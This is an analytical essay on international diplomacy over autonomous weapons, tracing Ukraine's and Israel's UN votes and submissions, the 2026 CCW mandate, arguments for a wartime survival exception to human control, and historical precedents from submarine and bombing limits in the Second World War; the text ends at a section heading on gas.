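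Israel probably voted no in 2025. On 6 November, the day the First Committee approved that year's text, Israel voted against a separate resolution on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In 2026 it was one of five states that voted no, along with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Ukraine was not one of the five, so it voted yes, abstained or was absent.

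Ukraine seems not to have explained its 2024 abstention publicly. The best clues to its reasons are how the four texts differ and which other states changed their votes that year.

### Objecting to limits or to the forum

In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report by September 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The second went further by arranging "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025, outside the CCW. It did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States then voted for the weaker text, so a yes vote did not mean that a government wanted a treaty.

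Representatives of 96 states attended the New York consultations in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the third resolution did not provide for another round of consultations. The resolution encouraged unspecified "further exchanges" and called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to begin negotiations.

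The 2024 resolution was the only one of the four that set up new talks outside the CCW. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted yes in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes again in 2025, the pattern expected of governments that objected only to leaving the CCW. Israel grew more hostile as the texts came closer to negotiations, as would be expected of a government that objected to limits on the weapons.

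Ukraine's votes fit neither pattern well. It abstained when the Assembly set up the New York talks, which suggests concern about the forum, but it did not vote yes again when a later text left the talks out. It may have had another objection to that text, or its delegate may have missed the 2025 vote. Ukraine did not vote no in 2026 on the most demanding of the four texts, which is evidence against outright hostility to a treaty.

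### Other states under threat

Seven states voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024. They were Nicaragua, Ukraine and five NATO members that border Russia or Ukraine (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). The regional pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may reflect diplomats in the region agreeing on a common position as much as each government's own fear of Russia.

Fear of Russia did not have the same effect everywhere. Finland, whose border with Russia is longer than any other NATO member's, voted yes in both years. So did Norway, Georgia and Moldova, where Russia keeps troops against the government's wishes. The Baltic states and Romania went back to voting yes in December 2025, when the plan for talks in New York was gone but Russia was still attacking Ukraine and still a threat to them.

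The two explanations may be connected. The CCW cannot adopt a new protocol unless Russia agrees. A majority of states could write a treaty without Russia outside the CCW, but Russia's neighbours would then face pressure to accept limits that Russia ignored. A government that fears Russia therefore has a reason to prefer the CCW, even if it does not object to limits that apply to both sides. This would explain the votes of the Baltic states and Romania, but it is an inference from the timing.

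A government under threat can also want limits. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an enemy equipped with Israeli loitering munitions, voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and co-sponsored the 2025 text. Lebanon voted yes in December 2024, days after a ceasefire in a war with Israel. Neither country can match its opponent's drones, so both have more to gain from restrictions than Ukraine or Israel, which build and use such weapons. A state's position may depend more on whether it expects autonomous weapons to help it or its enemy than on how much danger it is in.

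The United States changed its vote without facing an invasion. It supported the first two resolutions, did not vote yes in 2025, and voted no in 2026. President Trump returned to office in January 2025, between the second and third votes. The United States also switched from yes to no on the military AI resolution in 2025, saying the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare connects this to Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI, which is a peacetime motive.

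The American change may also explain Israel's. Israel was already at war when it abstained in 2023 and 2024, so the start of the war does not explain why it later began voting no. Antebi predicted in 2018 that Israel would find it easier to reject regulation if the United States and Russia did so first. The timing fits that prediction, although two years of fighting may also have made Israel value these weapons more.

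### Israel's 2024 submission

Israel gave its reasons in a written reply to the Secretary-General's request for views. It called the CCW the most suitable forum and warned that initiatives outside the CCW could duplicate its work and split states into different approaches. Israel had praised the CCW in similar terms in 2016 and 2019, so this part of its position predates the war.

In the submission, Israel also objected to new limits in any forum. It argued that the existing law of armed conflict was sufficient for any future use of lethal autonomous weapons, and that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'". In Israel's view, the ideas of control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability may help an army apply the law in some circumstances, but they are not rules in themselves, and it would be a mistake to frame prohibitions around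 them.

If human control is only one way of obeying the law, a commander can do without it whenever a weapon distinguishes targets well enough, as the Harpy arguably does with radars. In its submission, Israel does not answer Human Rights Watch's argument that the existing rules presuppose human judgment. It says only that lawyers should judge a weapon in its operational context, including "the type and level of human input in the process".

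Israel also opposed widening the talks from "lethal autonomous weapon systems" to autonomous weapon systems in general. Under the narrower term, a government could argue that the talks don't cover a weapon built to destroy radars, vehicles or incoming drones, even if people are likely to be near the target.

Israel's 2024 letter does not repeat Segev's 2019 promise that human judgment would "always" be part of the process. Israel has not withdrawn the promise, and a ten-paragraph letter need not restate every earlier position. But the letter was about this subject, and Israel wrote it while critics were accusing its army of handing decisions to software, so it had an obvious reason to repeat the promise if it wanted to reassure them.

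Israel objected to moving the talks out of the CCW, its preferred forum, but it also objected to what the talks were meant to produce. Human Rights Watch lists Israel with India, Russia and the United States as states that have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for binding negotiations in the CCW. In October 2026 Israel voted against asking the CCW to negotiate.

### Ukraine's 2025 submission and the summit texts

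Ukraine made its fullest statement on the subject in reply to a different request, under the Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. Ukraine had co-sponsored that resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. Three weeks earlier, Ukraine had abstained on a text about autonomous weapons, the weapons most relevant to its drone industry. Its support for the broader resolution shows that the abstention was not part of a general retreat from UN discussion of military AI.

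In the submission, Ukraine listed six risks. One was an arms race leading to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention". Another was that armies would rely so heavily on AI that they lost human control over critical military processes. Ukraine also warned against rushing immature software into weapons, especially software that identifies targets badly, because those weapons could strike indiscriminately and kill more civilians. The remaining risks were hacking, use of AI weapons that violates the law of armed conflict, and the lack of any international framework to stop such weapons from spreading.

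Several of these warnings apply to Ukraine's own programme. Its officers had seen recognition software mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian, and in 2026 its government shortened the process for getting new weapons to the front. Ukraine does not discuss this in its submission. It presents the risks as dangers to international peace, made worse by Russia's violations of the law, and says its own military AI serves "exclusively" to strengthen its defence under the UN Charter's right of self-defence.

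That right concerns whether a state may fight, not which weapons it may use or how much human control they need, and Ukraine did not claim otherwise. Ukraine also did not ask for a treaty, promise that a person would approve each attack, or mention the Defence Ministry's rule on final targeting. If the rule existed by then, Ukraine could have announced it in the submission, which would have turned an unpublished instruction into a public position that other governments could quote. Ukraine may have wanted to avoid being held to the rule, or its diplomats may not have known about it.

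Ukraine did not request a treaty, which is also hard to reconcile with a 2024 white paper from its digital ministry that favoured an international convention. Six months later, Ukraine abstained on a resolution meant to advance discussion of such rules. The abstention fits better with the concern in the paper about limits that would not bind Russia.

Ukraine joined more international texts on AI during the war than before it. According to the submission, it endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It also supported the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action, the main texts of two summits on responsible military AI (REAIM). It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, which deal with AI more generally. Before 2022, its nearest equivalent was an EU statement it joined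 in 2019.

Ukraine's list did not get shorter during the war, which counts against the idea that war simply makes governments less willing to talk about restraint. But joining these texts committed Ukraine to very little. None is a treaty, and both China and the United States signed the 2023 Call to Action, which suggests that it leaves states wide latitude. Ukraine also depended on arms from many of the governments behind the texts, so it had a diplomatic reason to join them regardless of its army's views on autonomy.

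Israel's 2024 submission does not mention the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts, so it does not show whether Israel accepts them. Ukraine co-sponsored the military AI resolution in 2024. Israel voted in 2025 against a similar text that did little more than encourage national and international efforts and arrange a three-day meeting. Ukraine has been more willing than Israel to support general statements about responsible AI, but neither has used them to accept a specific limit on its weapons.

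### The proposal to negotiate a protocol

By 2026 the argument had moved back to the CCW, whose expert group was due to finish its work before the Review Conference in November. Diplomats had been revising a "rolling text" of possible rules since 2024 under the group's Dutch chair. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). According to a UN transcript, the chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

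Delegates could agree on the report in September partly because it left open whether the elements would become law, so they could still disagree widely about what to do with it. UNN reported that the draft also no longer included a human check on targets.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold.

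### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. Observer organisations had long been allowed to take the floor, but *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported the day before that diplomats expected Russia to object to the European Union doing so. Russia then blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that delegates had to hold the whole week's talks informally. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he said that many delegations saw the EU as hypocritical because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine and said much less about Gaza. This was his personal opinion, but on his account the two wars had damaged relations between the delegations whose agreement the conference needed.

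The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Delegates replaced it with an instruction to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf added that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed at Russia's insistence.

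| Text | Task | Legal form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's mandate from 2023 | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | Left open | 2026 |
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate | Protocol | 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate | Protocol | 2028 |
| Agreed mandate | "Elaborate" an instrument | Left open | 2028 |

The agreed mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after drafting it whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding instrument.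 A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026) that the outcome was "disappointing" but could have been much worse.

Treaty supporters lost less from the mandate's change of verb than some of them suggested. Even with a mandate to negotiate, Russia or any other member could have refused the finished protocol in 2028. But supporters did lose the shared assumption that the result would be law and would forbid something. A government that agreed to negotiate a protocol and then rejected it would have had to explain itself, whereas under the agreed mandate it can say that it always expected guidelines.

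### Ukraine and Israel at the conference

According to Reuters, Israel, the United States and Russia opposed legally binding rules, while around 100 countries supported them. Israel's opposition matches its 2024 submission and its vote three weeks earlier.

Israel may have made the outcome it warned against more likely. Rauf expects the states that most want a treaty to consider leaving the CCW if the next two years produce nothing, as governments did to ban cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. Israel could not veto the rules they wrote, but it would not sign them either.

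Ukraine's position is much less clear. Neither Jurist nor Reuters names it among the states that led the push for a treaty or among those that resisted. A binding protocol that Russia accepted would limit the Russian drones that attack Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, but it would also limit the drones Ukraine uses to make up for its shortage of troops. Russia's refusal spared Ukraine from having to choose. A Ukrainian delegate could have supported a protocol in Geneva with little military risk, knowing that Russia would block it.

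Ukraine and Israel could each have blocked the final mandate, but neither did. By accepting it, they committed at most to taking part in drafting. The mandate leaves the legal form open and no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so Israel could accept it without giving up its view that existing law is enough, and Ukraine could accept it without disclosing its rule on final targeting.

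## The argument that a state fighting for survival may drop the limits

In their submissions to the UN, neither Ukraine nor Israel argued that a threat to the state's survival would justify giving up human control of weapons. People make that argument more openly outside diplomacy, particularly in Ukraine. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The state's existence is at stake.
2. Weapons that choose their own targets would give it a decisive advantage.
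3. The enemy already uses such weapons or soon will.
4. The limits that the state set for itself therefore no longer bind it.

### Who makes the argument

Mykhailo Fedorov has come closest to making the whole argument. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* reports that in spring 2026, as Ukraine's defence minister, he said that only autonomous weapons could give the world security, called them "the new nuclear weapons" and added that countries that had them would be protected. Campaigners draw the opposite lesson from a similar comparison, warning of an "Oppenheimer moment", according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Fedorov's comparison is weak as a claim about protection, because a nuclear weapon can deter an invader by threatening a loss that no invader would accept, while a drone that selects its own target does no more damage than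 one that a pilot aims.

Others make parts of this argument. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap accepts that letting AI decide on the use of force would be impractical in peacetime, but says that in war the technology lets Ukraine strike despite jamming. The article also quotes a Ukrainian serviceman, Yevgeny Ievlev, who credits unmanned technology with offsetting Russia's larger numbers. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that foreign backers of Ukraine's drone industry, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, regard AI drones as essential to stopping the Russian army. Antebi made a related argument about Israel in 2018, and the Belfer Center has made one about an American defence of Taiwan.

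Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This prediction does not show that states are entitled to do so. Hoskins also considers the human in the loop an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, dropping the approval step would remove little protection for civilians, but a government could instead give operators more time and freedom to refuse.

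### Whether survival depends on autonomy

Ukraine's existence was at stake in February 2022, when Russian troops advanced on Kyiv. By July 2026 the war had tilted in Ukraine's favour, according to Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, yet Fedorov was still pressing for more autonomy in weapons. That spring he had wanted to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, to halt the invasion and force a settlement. Ukraine is still in danger, but these are ordinary war aims, and a weapon that would help end a war sooner is different from one the state needs to survive.

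The premise that the state is fighting for survival fits Israel's campaign in Gaza less well. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in its attack of October 2023 but did not have the forces to conquer Israel. The premise would fit Taiwan better, since a successful Chinese invasion would end Taiwan's separate government.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" could override the rules protecting civilians only if the danger was both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by Nazi Germany. Walzer was discussing deliberate attacks on innocent people, which is a much larger step than no longer requiring a pilot's approval, so a smaller danger might justify the smaller step. But imminence still matters, because a war can last for years after the danger of immediate defeat has passed.

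The claim of a decisive advantage has less support. Most of the measured gain from guidance comes from software that completes a drone's dive at a target a person has chosen. Fedorov told Kramer that drones inflict about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front. People probably still choose or approve most of the drones' targets. Fedorov also said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio link in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it. Such drones therefore contributed little to Ukraine's improved position in mid-2026.

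A shortage of pilots doesn't make autonomy decisive either. Ukraine will make 6 to 7 million small first-person-view drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month, according to a Pentagon official quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. If each crew flew ten a day, about 1,700 crews of three to six people could fly them all, for a total of 5,000 to 10,000 people, not counting replacements for losses. Remote piloting, which Fedorov also favours, would protect those crews while leaving them in charge of the attack.

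Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, makes a narrower and better case. He told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a long-range drone loses contact with its operator. He said this happens far enough behind Russian lines that no Ukrainian troops are at risk. The advantage could be large, since without the software the drone often couldn't attack at all. But civilians there are still at risk, including people in Crimea whom Ukraine regards as its own citizens.

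### The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia

The best-known evidence for the premise about the enemy is an August 2026 New York Times report on a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. A Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that hit the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Each drone that investigators showed to reporters contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so specialists could read it. They found terrain images that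 helped the drone stay on course and code that showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack.

The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have approved the final attack or called it off. That does not prove that the drone selected a target, because a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates needs no operator either. The code is the important evidence, but the public accounts rely on Ukrainian specialists for what it contains. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia, working from photographs, confirmed only that the hardware was its own. Meduza notes that the New York Times photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

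The description "fully autonomous" is also open to question. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to choose the final target, reportedly a propane tank. If the operators' target was the station, the software was choosing only where to hit it, and the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the software would have attacked a propane tank wherever it recognised one, the drone was an autonomous weapon. The published accounts do not make clear which was the case.

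The software also did not choose the people who died. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences. That may describe the planned attack, but these deaths resulted from a navigation failure and a human decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Unless the station was a military objective, the attack would also have been unlawful if a person had piloted the drone.

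The evidence supports the claim that Russia is testing drones that make part of the targeting decision, but it does not show that Russia uses them routinely or tested them before Ukraine did. Ukraine says the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026, long after the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar. Fedorov's account of strikes in Crimea is better evidence than a manufacturer's account, because he had until recently run the ministry whose rule reportedly forbids such attacks. The ministry may have made an exception for tests, or set the rule aside. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean strikes.

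### Russia's position on human oversight

According to Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia also holds that people must remain accountable for lethal force, but that each state decides for itself how to ensure this. Russia therefore rejects an international standard such as "meaningful human control". The measures it lists include reliable design, realistic testing, trained operators, limits on target types, area and time, and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. On this view, a commander can exercise control by planning the mission and keeping the power to abort it, without approving each attack.

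A commander cannot abort an attack by a drone that has no antenna. Russia could reply that people chose the drone's destination and limited what its software would attack, and that nobody else may decide which safeguards Russia uses. Russia's position is so flexible that Ukraine learns almost nothing from it about what Russian drones will do.

Human control also does not guarantee lawful conduct. The Lieber Institute article describes Russian forces hunting civilians with fibre-optic drones, which stay under a pilot's control until impact. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, and total casualties rose by 120 per cent in a year. Ukraine would not address these attacks by matching the autonomy of Russia's weapons, because many of them depend on pilots who know what they are attacking.

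### How each side's expectations can remove a limit

At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

The table gives invented values for a simple version of the problem. The first number in each cell is the value to Ukraine and the second is the value to Russia. In this version, both states are assumed to prefer keeping human approval, because software makes serious mistakes, but neither wants to be the only one to keep it.

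| | Russia keeps approval | Russia drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Ukraine drops approval** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in Ukraine's view, that Russia will keep approval. Keeping approval is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to Ukraine on average. Dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so Ukraine does better to keep approval only if it thinks Russia is more likely than not to do the same. Reports of Russian drones without antennas lower Ukraine's estimate that Russia will keep approval, and a Ukrainian minister's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons lowers Russia's estimate that Ukraine will. Both states can therefore drop approval and get 2 each, even though both would have preferred to keep it and get 4 each.

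The game would be a prisoner's dilemma if dropping approval alone were worth 5 instead of 3. Each side would then gain a point by dropping approval whatever the other did, and reassurance would not help. Attacks near the front probably fit the payoffs in the table, because piloted drones work there and mistakes can kill an army's own soldiers. Long-range attacks without a link may be closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Even then, a side that dropped approval first might not keep its lead, since the enemy can buy the same small computer for a few hundred dollars.

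Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China in developing frontier AI. Armies at war would find restraint on drones harder to arrange, because a single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for approval before attacking. Ukraine could inspect the Molniya drones only because some of their computers survived and were unencrypted.

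Russia may also not have the preference shown for it in the table. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said during the Geneva conference in November that he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If Russia simply wants these weapons, no promise from Kyiv would change its choice.

### What the law requires when the enemy breaks it

A state may sometimes suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches it, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) does not allow this for the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under it, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Israel is not a party to the protocol, but the Geneva Conventions and customary law bind it regardless of what its enemies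 do.

Supporters of a survival exception could cite the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. But the court also held that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with humanitarian law, and the question it left open did not concern drones.

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. It must be a last resort, follow a warning, remain proportionate, have approval from the highest level of government and end when the enemy complies. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners and the wounded, and the first Additional Protocol extends the ban to civilians. A standing permission for drones to choose their own targets would not qualify as a reprisal, because it would not end when Russia complied. Russia's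 use of an autonomous drone would not justify a reprisal unless the attack itself was unlawful, since no treaty forbids autonomous weapons.

### Allies and the end of an emergency

Ukraine also has practical reasons for restraint. AP's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) reports that its drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said in August that his forces could strike seven times as many military targets in Crimea if allied money came faster. Experts told Komersant Ukrainian that widespread use of autonomous drones would depend on partners' help with microelectronics and software. Allies could make that help conditional on how Ukraine uses it.

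Ukraine joined Britain, Canada, France, Germany and others in signing the A Coruña principles on responsible military AI, but only 35 of the 85 governments at the summit signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the text drew less support than those of the first two summits. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said that Russian and Chinese progress made it urgent to develop AI as well as to use it responsibly. Fear of losing allied support is therefore more likely to stop Ukraine from openly renouncing human control than from loosening it quietly.

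An exception made in an emergency may also outlast it. Once factories build drones without antennas and crews train to use them, restoring human approval means changing the equipment and the tactics. Fedorov said that Ukraine's wider shift to drones had gone too far to reverse. NV reports that by July Ukraine had signed six agreements under its new arms-export scheme, and more than 20 other countries were seeking to join. Weapons that Ukraine developed under threat of conquest could therefore reach governments that face no such threat. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. A government could reduce the risk of an exception becoming permanent by publishing it with an end date, a defined area and a list of permitted targets.

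### Promises that a state may withdraw

The legal replies to this argument apply only to limits that the law already requires. Ukraine's rule on final targeting appears to be an internal ministry rule, the A Coruña principles are not binding, and Israel's assurance of human judgment was a diplomatic statement. A government can openly withdraw any of these without breaking the law, and it need not prove an emergency or point to the enemy's conduct. The survival argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to withdraw a political promise than as an excuse for breaking the law.

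Public statements occasionally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had shown that it meant to be bound. Nothing that Ukraine, Israel or Taiwan has said about human control is nearly as clear. More seriously for the argument, the law may already require some of the promised control. If Human Rights Watch is right that the rules on distinction and proportionality presuppose human judgment, a government that withdrew its promise would still have to exercise that judgment in each attack.

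A state's withdrawal from a commitment also has to be public to count. If a government keeps repeating a promise while its army ignores it, the government misleads allies who rely on the promise and leaves soldiers unsure which rule to follow.

### Incoming drones, armoured vehicles and people

The case for letting an interceptor fire on incoming drones without human approval depends on what the target is, not on whether the state's survival is at stake, so it holds even in a minor war.

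The argument is strongest for armoured vehicles. A state in danger of defeat has good reason to withdraw a promise to approve each target if its crews have no usable link to their drones and would otherwise have to let an armoured column pass. It would still have to take precautions, such as limiting the drones to a short period and to an area that civilians have left. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology mostly identified military equipment and not soldiers, so an exception for armoured vehicles would be close to the use Ukraine has been developing it for. The exception would not easily cover lorries on a road that civilians also use.

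The argument fails when the targets are people among civilians. The main obstacle is the law protecting civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders, which still applies when a state is under threat or when Russia violates it. Israel and Russia both suggest that machines may one day follow that law better than frightened or angry soldiers do. If someone showed that a weapon could, the case for using it would rest on its accuracy and would apply equally to a state whose survival was not in question.

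## What war did to earlier limits on submarines, bombing, gas and landmines

Before the Second World War, governments singled out three methods of fighting as inhumane: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using poison gas. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares what happened to each limit. Britain and Germany faced all three choices in the same war, so the stakes cannot explain why the limit on gas held and the other two failed. More recently, most of the states that gave up the landmine ban were not at war.

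### Submarines

In 1930 the main naval powers agreed in London that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close, according to the text in *Submarine and Place of Safety*. The signatories reaffirmed the rule in 1936 and invited other states to join. The parties listed in the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* include Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, landlocked states that gave up nothing by joining.

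Submarines rely on surprise, and the rule exposed them to aircraft and warships by making them surface to search ships. Germany still ordered its submarines to obey the rule at the start of the war, because Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and America. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the passenger liner Athenia and killed 112 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser, though the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that it had no guns.

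On 22 September 1939 a German staff officer proposed that the navy give "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used. Under his proposal, captains would write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the merchant ships for warships. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but one of his biographers says it was official policy. By October Germany was attacking most British shipping without restriction, and Britain did the same to German shipping from the spring of 1940.

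The United States abandoned the rule faster. At 17:52 Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. He could do so because he had prepared the decision in advance. Rear Admiral James Wisecup (2010), in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, recounts that an admiral recommended the policy in a March 1941 memorandum and that the General Board, a panel of senior officers, rejected it. Stark kept the memorandum and privately told the commander in the Philippines what to expect. He did not ask the State Department because he knew it would never consent. No known document shows that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

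American submarine crews had trained to fight warships, and many commanders believed that a captain who torpedoed a merchant ship without warning could be hunted down as a pirate. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, reports that the first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorisation to ignore the London rule. The navy set no new limits in its place, and one captain, taking his orders literally, destroyed several sampans, or small wooden boats. When the navy reissued its rulebook in April 1944, it kept the text binding American submarines to the London rule. A researcher who compared only the 1941 and 1944 editions would wrongly conclude that the United States had kept its commitment.

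American submarines eventually sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, and the blockade spread hunger through Japan and its garrisons. But faulty torpedoes and cautious commanders limited the submarines to sinking 180 ships by the end of 1942, so the navy gave up the rule well before it had evidence of how much it would gain.

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on those violations. In the judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, the judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait north of Denmark, and Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The Swedish legal site lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* lists the rule as still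 in force, with 53 parties.

The submarine rule is the closest of the four cases to human control of drones. It limited how crews used submarines but did not ban them, so a navy could drop the rule by sending one message, without building or buying anything. Obeying it meant giving up part of the weapon's advantage, as a drone crew does when it calls off an attack because the radio link has failed.

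### Bombing

No treaty specifically limited aerial bombing, but when the war began Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. The agreement broke down in stages, and at each stage a government could say it had not been the first to break it.

German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Historians still dispute whether those cities counted as defended, which would have made the attacks permissible under the rules of the time. On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved an offensive against German industry. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked during the battle for France, or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own.

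On 24 August 1940 twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and dropped their bombs on the city, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and the German air force sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. Churchill ordered a reply the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Germany began its sustained bombing of London two weeks later. From 1942 Britain deliberately attacked the residential areas of German cities, while its air minister kept telling Parliament that the targets were military.

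Legro suspects that Churchill recognised the London raid as an accident and used it to justify bombing Berlin. Twelve aircraft were too few to signal a deliberate change of policy, and Churchill had been discussing a raid on Berlin since July, with 1 September as a planning date. Legro attributes the two governments' different reactions to their air forces. The RAF had taught since the 1920s that bombing could break an enemy's will, whereas the Luftwaffe had planned mainly to support the army.

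Britain's situation is at least as good an explanation. After France fell, bombers were one of the few means Britain had of striking Germany, and in July 1940 Churchill wrote that he could see no other "way through". Legro replies that the bombers could have attacked the invasion fleet or helped in the war at sea, and that the RAF's beliefs made bombing cities look like the natural choice. His point is fair, but the turn to bombing cities probably took both the beliefs and the desperation. Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May, when the RAF's doctrine was the same and France was still fighting.

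### Gas

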